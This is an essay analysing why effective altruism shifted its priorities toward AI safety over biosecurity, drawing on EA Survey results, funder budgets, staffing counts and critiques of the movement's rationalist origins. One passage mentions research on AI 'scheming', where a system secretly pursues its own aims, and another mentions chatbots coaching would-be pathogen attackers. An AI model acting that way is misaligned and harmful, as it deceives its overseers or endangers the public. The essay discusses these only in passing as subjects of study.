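# Sociological explanations for effective altruism's turn toward AI over biosecurity

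## What shifted, and what do critics say caused it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organisations that try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. It took shape in the late 2000s around the moral philosophy of Peter Singer, the work of younger philosophers such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its classic early recommendation was to buy mosquito nets for families in sub-Saharan Africa. From early on, EA overlapped with the rationalist community, which grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. Members of that community care about how to reason well and what advanced AI might do.

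Over the following decade, many effective altruists turned from global poverty towards existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The usual argument for the turn is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration, or among the most important, in deciding what to do. If the future could hold trillions of people, cutting it short would be worse than almost any harm to people alive today. The main fields became AI safety, which is technical and policy work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, and biosecurity, which is work to prevent or limit pandemics. Effective altruists are mainly concerned with engineered pandemics, so their practical projects include stockpiles of respirators and early-warning systems that can detect previously unknown pathogens.

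The AI and biosecurity fields shared funders, career advisers and much of their reasoning. AI has since become the higher priority, and some critics, including a few within the effective altruism community, doubt that evidence is the main reason. They offer a sociological explanation, which accounts for a belief or choice by social causes such as origins, status, careers and money, whether or not the belief is true. The belief here is AI priority, the view that AI risk deserves more of the community's resources than biosecurity does. Its defenders answer that the view should be judged by its arguments, however people came to hold it.

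The size of the shift depends on whether one measures opinions, jobs or grants, which have changed at different speeds.

### What effective altruists say they prioritise

The longest record of opinion is the EA Survey, which researchers at Rethink Priorities analyse. It began collecting detailed ratings of causes in 2015. Its respondents are volunteers from the community, not a random sample, and highly engaged people are more likely to answer. The published trends compare each edition's respondents as a group and don't track individuals between editions.

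Respondents rate each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). A 2 means that the cause should get some resources but isn't a priority, a 3 that it deserves significant resources but less than the top priorities, and a 4 that it should be a near-top priority. Respondents can give more than one cause a 5, and in 2019, 16.5% of those who named any top priority did so.

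Surveyors have asked about AI since 2015. They listed biosecurity separately only from 2018, so the comparison starts there.

| Survey | AI risk | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Third by average rating | Fifth by average rating; 4% of top-priority answers, as in 2018 |
| 2020 | Joint second by average rating | In the group just below; 6% top priority |
| 2022 | Joint first with global poverty | Close behind; half of respondents said near-top |
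| 2024 | Joint first with global poverty; 35% top priority | Third; 15% top priority and 47% near-top |

About 1,850 people answered the cause questions in 2024. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary for Rethink Priorities, that 62% put biosecurity at or near the top and around 70% did the same for AI. Many people rated biosecurity near the top but relatively few put it first, so AI leads by 20 percentage points when only the strongest answer is counted and by about 8 when the second strongest is included.

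AI's rating has climbed steadily since 2015. Biosecurity's rose sharply between the 2020 and 2022 surveys, and the COVID-19 pandemic is an obvious possible reason. By 2022 the two causes were rated almost equally, and individual respondents were about as likely to rate biosecurity above AI as below it. Biosecurity's rating then fell between 2022 and 2024, while AI's kept rising. Ballan dates the peak in ratings for most causes to around 2020, but biosecurity seems to have peaked one survey later.

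The drop in biosecurity's ratings is fairly recent and fairly modest. Biosecurity has lost ground since 2022 and relative to AI, but it has probably not fallen below its pre-pandemic level. In 2019, according to Rethink Charity, which ran the survey that year, between 44% and 49% of respondents rated each cause a top or near-top priority. By 2024, AI's share had risen by more than 20 points and biosecurity's by about 15. The share calling biosecurity the top priority also appears to have risen, from 6% in 2020 to 15% in 2024. The exact size of that rise is uncertain because the earlier write-ups did not always use the same base for their percentages, but a change of base is unlikely to explain all of it.

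The average ratings could also have shifted without anyone changing their mind. Around 3,000 people rated causes in 2022, and the 2024 sample was more than a third smaller. The people who stopped answering may have been disproportionately keen on biosecurity, or those who stayed may have been more engaged, and engaged respondents rate AI higher. Either would be a selection effect, a pattern produced by who joins, stays or is heard. Rethink Charity gave a similar warning in 2019 about a shift in climate change's standing as a cause. Without data on the same people over time, its analysts could not distinguish uneven sampling from veterans changing their preferences or newcomers bringing different ones.

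### People and money

The gap between the two fields is much larger in headcount than in opinion. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the EA Forum, estimates that AI safety has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. Technical work grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and rapidly afterwards. In biosecurity, a rough 2026 tally found about 160 people worldwide working full-time to reduce existential risk from pathogens.

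The two tallies give a ratio of about seven to one, which is too high to take at face value. The biosecurity tally leaves out people for whom biosecurity is one duty among several, and people whose work helps with the worst pandemics without aiming at them. The AI tally, however, includes the European AI Office and the Ada Lovelace Institute, where much of the work concerns other harms from AI. It also counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of them belong on the list. Apart Research appears twice among the technical organisations. Another commenter argued that the method misses many academics who work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation with that label, and he expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting. I think AI safety employs several times as many people as biosecurity.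 It is harder to tell whether the gap has widened since 2022, because there is no earlier biosecurity tally that follows the same rules.

The pipelines for new staff probably favour AI safety even more than current staffing does. Fellowship programmes in AI safety may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey could name only one programme devoted exclusively to recruiting people into biosecurity, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, though organisers replied with a list of student research programmes that have biosecurity tracks. Abbey works at Coefficient Giving, the large EA-aligned funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. She writes that she and her colleagues now think biosecurity is likely neglected relative to AI safety "on the margin", meaning that the next person or dollar would probably do more good in biosecurity. Someone can believe that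 and still think AI deserves more resources in total. The EA Survey covers only views on overall resources, so it cannot detect a change of mind about the next dollar.

The best figures on grants come from the funder itself. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time the figures were published. Its predecessor, Open Philanthropy, had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI in its entire history up to 2022, less than the $352 million Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

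In the years that can be compared, the community's largest funder heavily favoured AI safety over biosecurity, but the ratio barely changed. AI safety received 5.6 times as much in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025, as both budgets slightly more than doubled. If biosecurity funding continues at its 2026 pace through December, it will end the year somewhere above $200 million, which would leave the ratio at five to one or a little less.

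The AI figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and may leave out governance. Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to its 2026 recruitment notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. If the AI figures exclude that money, the 2025 ratio is closer to 7.5 to one, and the trend is uncertain without a matching figure for 2024. Plans have also changed quickly. The notice projected about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together in 2026, while the later announcement projected more than that for AI safety alone.

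Grants from effective altruists are a small part of what the world spends on biological threats. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an older profile by the movement's main career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, put total biosecurity spending at billions of dollars a year, or roughly $1 billion after adjusting for a guess at how much of it bears on the worst cases. A donor who knew this might give less to biosecurity without thinking it any less important. The organisation's *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* still counts the problem among the most pressing in the world.

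The two fields have also become harder to separate. One of the main worries about advanced AI is that it will help someone build a pathogen, so a specialist who tests whether a chatbot will coach a would-be attacker could be counted in either field. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team has been recruiting people to work on this overlap. Some of what looks like a move from biosecurity to AI may therefore be biosecurity work that is now counted as AI work.

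### The four explanations

One explanation traces the shift to the rationalist community, whose members were discussing the dangers of superhuman AI before effective altruism had a name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, was already researching those dangers. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, a critical account from 2022, counts that research among the movement's original ingredients, alongside applied ethics and evidence-based philanthropy. On this account, a movement that recruits many of its members from LessWrong, a forum where AI is considered the main danger, will tend to reach the same conclusion, and there was no comparable forum for pandemics.

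A second explanation focuses on the movement's founders and funders. MIT Technology Review observed that the threats longtermists worry about "just happen to align with" research areas of the original EA cohort. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the magazine how this could happen without anyone intending it. In his account, a handful of funders share an outlook and select, perhaps unconsciously, for ideas that fit it, and researchers who want grants and promotion learn to talk the same way. Kemp does not reject longtermism outright and is himself a longtermist by some definitions.

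Another explanation is the appeal of AI itself, which attracts people who like mathematics, programming and puzzles about minds, and which has been the exciting field since about 2020. The clearest statement of this comes from an exchange on the EA Forum. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* argues that too many people have moved into AI alignment and too few work on biological threats, and suggests that bad incentives may be to blame, because AI work carries higher status and builds a better career. A commenter disagreed, pointing to secrecy in biosecurity and a weaker case that pathogens could cause extinction. The writer who replied accepted both points, and agreed that the biggest factor was probably biosecurity's failure to train people and make itself known, which secrecy had made worse. But the same writer guessed that social effects, better pay and "AI being really cool and interesting and fast-moving"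 mattered more than the relative strength of the extinction case, or at least had a bigger effect on the writer's own choices. This is one person's account of one career, but people seldom volunteer such an admission, and it usefully compares the social causes with the strength of the argument.

The fourth explanation is closeness to AI laboratories. Some AI safety jobs are at the companies that build the most capable systems. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 85 of the roughly 620 active technical staff in the 2025 list. Effective altruists work at these companies, share houses and conferences with people who do, and in some cases have money invested in them. On this account, proximity makes AI feel urgent and working on it feel natural, and it gives people a stake in AI being the most important thing in the world. Biosecurity has no employers with the same mixture of wealth,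 glamour and social overlap with effective altruists.

The four explanations overlap, and all can be partly true. A programmer who found LessWrong at nineteen, enjoyed the arguments about AI, took a grant from Open Philanthropy and then a job at Anthropic would be evidence for all four. Competing explanations involve either no bias or a different kind of social cause: forecasts now put transformative AI sooner, governments have become more open to AI policy, shocks such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 have disrupted funding, and norms of secrecy have made biosecurity hard to enter.

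### AI rather than what?

People who ask why effective altruists favour AI usually have an alternative in mind, and the answer depends on which one. An excellent explanation of why effective altruists favour AI over mosquito nets may not explain why they favour it over biosecurity.

Most published criticism addresses the first shift. MIT Technology Review introduces longtermism as a concern with threats such as an AI revolt or international biological warfare, and later groups biosecurity with AI alignment as causes where it is hard to hold anyone accountable for results. In the same article, AI researcher Timnit Gebru finds it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. But she is comparing that work with helping people who are starving now. Kemp objects to a techno-utopian outlook in the study of existential risk as a whole, which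 would influence research on pathogens too.

The magazine's opening example shows that this kind of criticism does little to distinguish AI from biosecurity. Carrick Flynn, whom it calls effective altruism's first political candidate, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with $11 million from a political action committee set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk. His platform gave priority to economic growth and to preparing for pandemics and other disasters, whereas we would expect it to have emphasised AI if founders' tastes and cryptocurrency money had simply pushed the movement in that direction.

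A factor can explain why AI gained on biosecurity only if it affects AI alone or affects AI more strongly. Suppose donors' fondness for grand, speculative dangers adds one point to the rating of every existential risk. AI and biosecurity both rise from 3 to 4, while global poverty's rating doesn't change. This would fully explain why both causes overtook poverty, but the gap between them would still be zero.

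The best-documented shift of opinion inside the community has the same limitation. In 2019, Rethink Charity found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Most of those who switched had left global poverty, and most had moved to the "Long Term Future" category, which covers catastrophic and existential risks and so includes both AI and engineered pandemics. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that something about taking part in effective altruism is associated with moving away from global poverty, but it is much weaker evidence about the choice between AI and biosecurity.

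A general interest in existential risk might still help AI more than biosecurity if the two causes have different supporters, and there is some evidence that they do. When Rethink Charity had people choose a single broad cause, 85% of those who had rated AI a top priority chose the long-term future, compared with 55% of those who had rated biosecurity one. Many people care about pandemics for reasons other than the long-term future. A rise in longtermism could therefore widen the gap slightly on its own. But this explanation doesn't fit the dates very well, because average agreement with longtermism fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, when the gap opened.

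Those dates are also a problem for the sociological explanations. The movement had the same origins and founders in 2024 as in 2022, when respondents rated AI and biosecurity about equally. A fixed cause can explain a fixed difference, such as a funder giving five or six times as much to one field as to the other two years running, but it needs a trigger to explain a change. The obvious candidate is the visible jump in what AI systems could do after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and a community shaped by LessWrong might have reacted to it more strongly than other people did. But this weakens the critics' case, because the jump is also evidence and would have influenced some people with no rationalist background.

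## Did the rationalist community's origins favour AI over biosecurity?

AI had a long head start over biosecurity in the circles from which effective altruism recruited. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from about 2000, years before effective altruism took shape. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent AI safety researchers credit their decision to join the field to his work on existential risk and his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of the risk from AI. He imagined a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, which uses up everything within reach, including people, because its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

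Someone who had spent a year on LessWrong had probably read arguments about AI risk before meeting an effective altruist. Newcomers to effective altruism were less likely to already know the case for biosecurity.

### LessWrong as a way in

LessWrong was once among the main routes into effective altruism. In the 2014 EA Survey, it was one of the three most common places respondents had first heard of the movement, along with friends and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. By 2019, Rethink Priorities found, LessWrong accounted for 9.6% of first encounters, level with 80,000 Hours and behind personal contact at 14%. *EA Survey 2022* lists it among the sources that have become less common, along with Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists.

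Effective altruists who belong to LessWrong favour AI more than those who don't. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that LessWrong members were more likely to choose AI as the top cause, and that the association was larger for people who also belonged to the EA Forum. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that, after adjusting for other characteristics, LessWrong members' odds of calling AI the top priority were 2.5 times those of non-members (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4).

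If 20% of non-members put AI first, their odds of doing so are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.5 gives members odds of 0.625, which means about 38% of them put AI first. That is a big difference between the two groups, but it has less effect on the community's overall view. If one respondent in five belonged to LessWrong, about 24% of all respondents would put AI first, compared with 20% if none did.

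The 2019 results list only the largest associations, those with an odds ratio close to 2 or higher. LessWrong membership had an association of this size with higher ratings of AI and lower ratings of global poverty, but not with ratings of biosecurity, though it may have had a smaller one. Even so, LessWrong members seem to have been particularly enthusiastic about AI, beyond any general interest in existential risk, which would have raised ratings of AI and biosecurity equally.

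The 2019 models for individual causes explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in ratings, and the analysts thought the models probably overstated the associations. The write-ups also report LessWrong's effect by membership rather than by how people first came to effective altruism. Someone could join effective altruism because of malaria, come to worry about AI, and only then open a LessWrong account.

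80,000 Hours was another channel besides LessWrong. People who came to effective altruism through it had 1.9 times the odds of prioritising AI in 2019, close to but below the figure for LessWrong members. As LessWrong shrank as a source of recruits, 80,000 Hours grew, so arguments that began with rationalists could have reached people who never visited their forum. But 80,000 Hours also promoted biosecurity, and in 2018 people who had received its coaching rated both causes more highly.

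### How a community passes on its priorities

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied the AI side of this process in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed's team argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", held together by members recruiting one another and building on one another's work.

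*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives the four sites of community life that they examined:

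- career advice and web forums, which bring people in and tell them where to work
- AI forecasting, which attaches dates and probabilities to advanced AI
- AI safety research, much of which appears on forums without peer review
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community cares about

In Ahmed's account of recruitment, the people she and her colleagues noticed had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They started with blogs and moved on to the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord's book also covers engineered pandemics, but no book on the list is devoted to pathogens the way *Superintelligence* is devoted to AI.

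Trust and reputation help determine who is heard. The AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet a "random person from the internet". Neither practice is sinister, and hiring acquaintances is common when time is short, but both give newcomers who want to advance a reason to learn how established members think.

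Ahmed, a critic of the field, told Overthink that its rise would not have happened without hundreds of millions of philanthropic dollars. She also said that most of the people she had interviewed were earnest, and that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Some acquaintances wore effective altruism merchandise but told her they just liked the community and didn't identify with the movement. That is decent evidence that people stay for the community as well as the ideas.

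However, the study lacks the comparison needed to explain why AI took priority over biosecurity. The team looked for social networks and institutions that support AI safety and found many, but biosecurity specialists also have career advisers, conferences and colleagues they trust. Without a similar study of biosecurity, nobody can say how much weaker its networks and institutions are or whether the difference changed anyone's priorities.

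### Growing up outside universities

Unlike biosecurity, AI safety grew up largely outside universities, partly because academics rejected it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off the people worried about alignment (making an AI system act in accordance with human values) as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

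The community responded by building its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Krueger wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that researchers outside academia gave him three main reasons for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were busy with other things. Speed was another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in a fast-moving field.

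An effective altruist could therefore read about AI safety, train in it, publish on it and get a job in it without leaving the community. Someone who wants to work on biosecurity, by contrast, has to learn biology, medicine or public-health policy, usually at institutions with no ties to LessWrong. Some will have colleagues who find the community's focus on extinction odd. This difference could have led more effective altruists into AI careers even if everyone had thought the two risks equally serious.

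Insularity can also weaken the evidence. Transformer quotes researchers who compare current studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They warn that a small, tight-knit group of worried people may over-interpret what it sees, though they take the risk of scheming seriously and want better studies of it. Their warning is a reason for outsiders to check the community's findings, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

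AI safety research has also become less isolated from universities. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. The field's separation from universities probably explains its early development better than the recent influx of people.

### Ideology and homogeneity

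Some critics look for the cause further back than LessWrong. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to transcend human limits through technology. In their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that this tradition's discriminatory attitudes persist among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers know how to make those safe. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal.

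That question is different from why effective altruists rank AI above pandemics, but the thesis does suggest an answer. In this worldview, both paradise and ruin are possible, and only AI could lead to both. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the same tension and traces it to cybernetics and transhumanism. Someone who believes that a well-made AI could bring about a utopia can work on AI both to achieve that utopia and to prevent a disaster, whereas biosecurity can at best prevent a disaster.

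A common reply to Gebru and Torres is that the bundle groups people with opposite goals. Some want to build AGI as fast as possible and others want to stop it altogether, so a shared ideology can't explain why someone holds one position and not the other. Ahmed's interviews partly fit this reply, since they included people in AI safety with a range of motives. Concern about powerful machines is also older than most of the bundle. Wang cites a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable.

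In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk, that it rests on a moral outlook few people share, and that it neglects methods from established fields of risk assessment. They wanted a more diverse field, with democratic control over the policies it recommends. Researchers who share a background may also share blind spots, which they are unlikely to notice in each other.

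Defenders commonly answer that people don't need an unusual moral outlook to oppose human extinction, because the deaths of everyone alive would be bad enough. This is a good answer to the claim that the field depends on techno-utopian ethics, but a weaker one to the complaint about homogeneity, because people with similar training can share mistaken probability estimates as easily as mistaken values. But homogeneity helps explain AI's lead over biosecurity only if it raised estimates of AI risk more than those of pandemic risk.

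### Who rates AI highly?

The 2024 EA Survey asked respondents how engaged they were with the movement and whether they agreed with a list of ideas associated with it. Their answers showed different patterns for AI and biosecurity.

| | AI risk | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged respondents, compared with others | Higher ratings | Similar ratings |
| Longtermism | Moderate positive association | No strong association |
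| Risk neutrality | Moderate positive association | No strong association |
| Deferring to mainstream experts | Negative association | No strong association |

A risk-neutral donor cares only about the average result, and so is indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a hundred. People who rated AI higher were also more likely to support low-probability, high-impact projects and to think that most of the future's value lies in digital minds.

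People who rate AI highly as a priority therefore tend to share a set of other beliefs, while supporters of biosecurity disagree about those beliefs. Critics would expect this pattern if prioritising AI were part of a community's worldview. Defenders would also expect it if the case for AI depended on those beliefs, since people who accept the premises should be more likely to accept the conclusion.

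The finding about experts is similarly ambiguous. When most academics dismissed alignment, anyone who deferred to them had little reason to rate AI highly. A community that admires independent thinking would show this pattern, but so would any group that had examined a disputed question and sided with the minority. Prioritising biosecurity requires less disagreement with experts, because mainstream experts already accept that pandemics are dangerous.

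Engagement is harder still to interpret, because three different processes would each leave engaged people rating AI higher. Suppose a student joins a university group and cares about AI and pandemics equally. If her new friends all talk about AI, and after a year she rates it a 5 because they do, that is socialisation. If her own view never changes, but a friend who cares mainly about malaria gets bored with the AI talk and stops coming, the people who remain are keener on AI on average, which is a selection effect. Or she might read the arguments carefully and find them convincing, while her less engaged friends never do. All three processes can also leave biosecurity's ratings flat, since everyone lived through COVID-19 and could learn that pandemics matter without joining a group.

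Some evidence suggests that selection plays a part. Moss and Schmiess reported in *EA Survey 2020* that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement. A reader replied that many people they knew had lost interest because the movement had turned towards speculation about the future, and one of the analysts agreed that this could explain part of the pattern. In 2019, differing cause preferences were the second most common reason respondents gave for their declining interest. The analyst also noted that time spent in the movement predicted priorities less clearly than engagement did. Among equally engaged people, veterans and newcomers mostly had similar views. If the movement had slowly converted its members, the veterans should have been noticeably more longtermist.

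Selection can't be the full explanation, because so many respondents in 2019 said they had switched causes. Comparing two later editions of the survey is more useful for explaining the choice between AI and biosecurity. In a discussion attached to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, an analyst reported that highly engaged respondents in 2022 gave both AI and biosecurity higher priority than other respondents did. By 2024 they still rated AI higher, but rated biosecurity about the same as everyone else. Since biosecurity's average rating fell between those years, it probably fell furthest among the most engaged. They have the most exposure to the community's opinions, which gives the critics some support. But they are also the most likely to have followed AI closely during two years of rapid progress, and the smaller 2024 sample may account for part of the drop.

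### Can old origins explain a recent change?

A constant influence can produce a steady trend. If 10% of a group puts AI first and 5% of the others adopt that view each year, the share reaches 46% after ten years, assuming nobody joins or leaves, even though the pressure on each person never changes. AI's long rise looks a little like this. Hurford and Barnett, in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, reported growing support for AI in the 2017 survey, before the pandemic and before most people had heard of language models. So the community's origins could have been influencing members in favour of AI all along.

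Biosecurity's rise and fall around the pandemic don't fit the idea that rationalist habits steadily drew people from biosecurity to AI, though COVID-19 could have masked such an effect for a while. The rise also shows that the community could respond to evidence about pandemics when there was plenty of it.

Recruitment trends also count against this explanation. AI's ratings kept rising while LessWrong became a less common route into the movement, and Rethink Priorities had already found in 2018 that newer members were less likely to belong to LessWrong or the EA Forum. If AI's lead had depended on a supply of new rationalists, it should have stalled. For rationalist origins to have been decisive, the ideas must have spread well beyond LessWrong by then, perhaps through 80,000 Hours and friends of friends. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any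 effective altruist could have picked up the ideas from someone.

A better version of the explanation is that the community's origins affected which evidence it was ready to act on. When language models improved quickly after 2020, effective altruists already had theories about dangerous AI, people who had worked on the problem for years, and organisations that could hire. A group without that history might have thought mainly about the models' effects on jobs or copyright. After COVID-19, effective altruists were concerned about pandemics but had far fewer places for people who shared that concern to work. On this view, both events changed opinion, but the community was better equipped to help people start careers in AI.

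If rationalist ideas made people more ready to respond to AI progress, LessWrong members' ratings of AI should have risen more after ChatGPT than those of otherwise similar effective altruists, unless the members' ratings were already too high to rise much. The 2024 survey's analysis can't test this because it compared respondents by age, gender, ethnicity, student status, engagement and years in the movement, but not by LessWrong membership.

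## Were effective altruism's founders committed to AI from the start?

Rationalist ideas about AI would have spread through effective altruism most easily if its founders already held them. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) makes the fullest case that they did. She argues that the movement's leaders cared about existential risk from the beginning and later talked about it more openly, so effective altruism never really turned to it from global poverty.

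### One movement, two audiences

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the community's public forums and websites without taking part. She collected over 12,000 texts and based her paper on 4,836 of them. These include 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia, a utilitarian forum where several founders wrote before the movement had a name. She also traced grants between organisations and used archived web pages to see how they had changed their descriptions of themselves.

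She relied on what members had written to one another instead of interviewing them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which coordinates much of the movement, coaches people on how to talk to journalists and researchers, so she expected interviews to be less candid. Nobody can rewrite a 2011 forum post to fit what they believe in 2022, but she also couldn't ask the founders how they had ranked the causes at the time. She gave priority to posts by leaders and discussions of outreach, which were bound to talk a lot about messaging. She quotes remarks but doesn't count them, so it is hard to tell how typical the most striking ones were.

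Gleiberman distinguishes public-facing effective altruism, which is about giving to proven charities for the world's poorest people, from core effective altruism, which is about existential risk and above all AI. She argues that the same phrases have different meanings in each. In the public version, "impartiality" means caring about people however far away they live, while in the core version it means caring about people however far in the future they live. "Evidence and reason" means randomised trials to the public audience and estimates of expected value to the core one. A newcomer can agree with every phrase and only later discover what committed members mean by it.

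The two versions are connected by a "funnel", an idea CEA borrowed from marketing and described in 2018. People enter at the top as an audience, and some go on to become followers, participants, contributors and finally core members. Someone might read a newspaper article about malaria nets, pledge a tenth of their income, join a local group, and a few years later take a job in AI safety. In 2017, Hurford and Barnett described the same pattern in the movement's own survey, where poverty appealed most to newcomers and AI became more appealing with time and exposure.

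Gleiberman thinks this process indoctrinates people. Each step follows from something they have already accepted, so they can reach a startling conclusion without checking it against reality. But teachers of most difficult subjects also start with what their students already accept. We can't tell from the order of the lessons whether the later ones are wrong, or whether the teachers were honest about what they planned to teach later.

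A group's priorities can also change without anyone changing their mind, if people with one view are more likely to stay involved. Suppose 1,000 people hear about effective altruism and 200 of them care most about AI. At each of three stages of involvement, 70% of the people who favour AI continue, but only 50% of the others do. About 69 of the AI group reach the core, along with 100 others, so the share who favour AI rises from 20% to about 41%.

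### What the founders knew, wanted and said

Gleiberman claims that the founders knew the arguments about AI early, that they already gave AI priority, and that they concealed this from the public. These claims need different evidence, and her evidence about five early figures supports some much more strongly than others.

| Person | Role | Early evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Co-founded Giving What We Can and CEA | Wrote with Nick Bostrom in 2004; was working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can |
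| William MacAskill | Co-founded Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and CEA | Included existential risk among the causes he discussed in forum posts from 2010 to 2012 |
| Nick Beckstead | Co-founded CEA and the first US chapter of Giving What We Can | Was discussing existential risk by 2010; wrote a 2013 dissertation on the overwhelming importance of the far future |
| Carl Shulman | Influential researcher and adviser | Set out an agenda in 2007 that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to later longtermism |
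| Jason Matheny | Introduced Ord to health metrics for comparing charities | Argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations |

There is very strong evidence that the founders knew the arguments early. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that he thought Bostrom had introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. People who worked with Bostrom or wrote on the same forums as Yudkowsky would almost certainly have come across the argument that AI was one of the main dangers.

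The evidence that the founders gave AI priority is much patchier. Beckstead's dissertation and Shulman's post show an early commitment to the far future. MacAskill's writings show that he took existential risk seriously, which is a weaker commitment. In 2012 he noted approvingly that new effective altruists tended to begin with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the case for reducing existential risk. Ord founded an organisation whose members originally pledged at least 10% of their income to fighting poverty in developing countries, which would have been an indirect way to promote AI safety. Gleiberman concludes that the founders considered poverty relief merely a first step in converting recruits, but most of her evidence about Ord and MacAskill fits the simpler reading that they cared about both causes.

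The best evidence for concealment is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia about the organisation that became 80,000 Hours. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, said that its most committed members were heavily interested in existential risk, and estimated that 10–15% of the general membership were too. When a reader pointed out that the new organisation only talked about "lives saved", the leader replied that this was exactly right, and that it should use that language in public, let committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources there if an excellent opportunity arose.

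Others were similarly frank. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, said in 2015 that even people like him who supported AI risk charities thought they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jonas Vollmer, who helped found a group that raised money for effective charities, said in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to fundraise for poverty relief. Some recruits felt misled. Jan Kulveit joined in 2016 and agreed with the focus on the far future, but was uneasy about the gap between the public material and what the core believed. With some exaggeration, he compared it to a conspiracy or a church.

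The founders discussed existential risk openly, though, on public forums and often under their own names. Peter Singer co-wrote an essay on preventing human extinction with Beckstead in 2013, and the final chapter of his popular 2015 book on effective altruism discusses the risk from AI at some length. Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as hidden in plain sight and doesn't doubt that its supporters sincerely believed they were doing good. Her documents support a charge of selective emphasis, which gave some newcomers fair grounds for complaint, but they don't show that the founders shared a plan to deceive.

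Some people who promoted poverty relief also sincerely believed in it. *Revisiting Why Global Poverty* (2022) discusses a talk its author gave at the 2015 effective altruism conference, arguing that building the movement was the highest priority and that poverty was the best option for direct work. By 2022, the author was unhappy with how the talk had treated existential risk, which looks like an ordinary change of mind.

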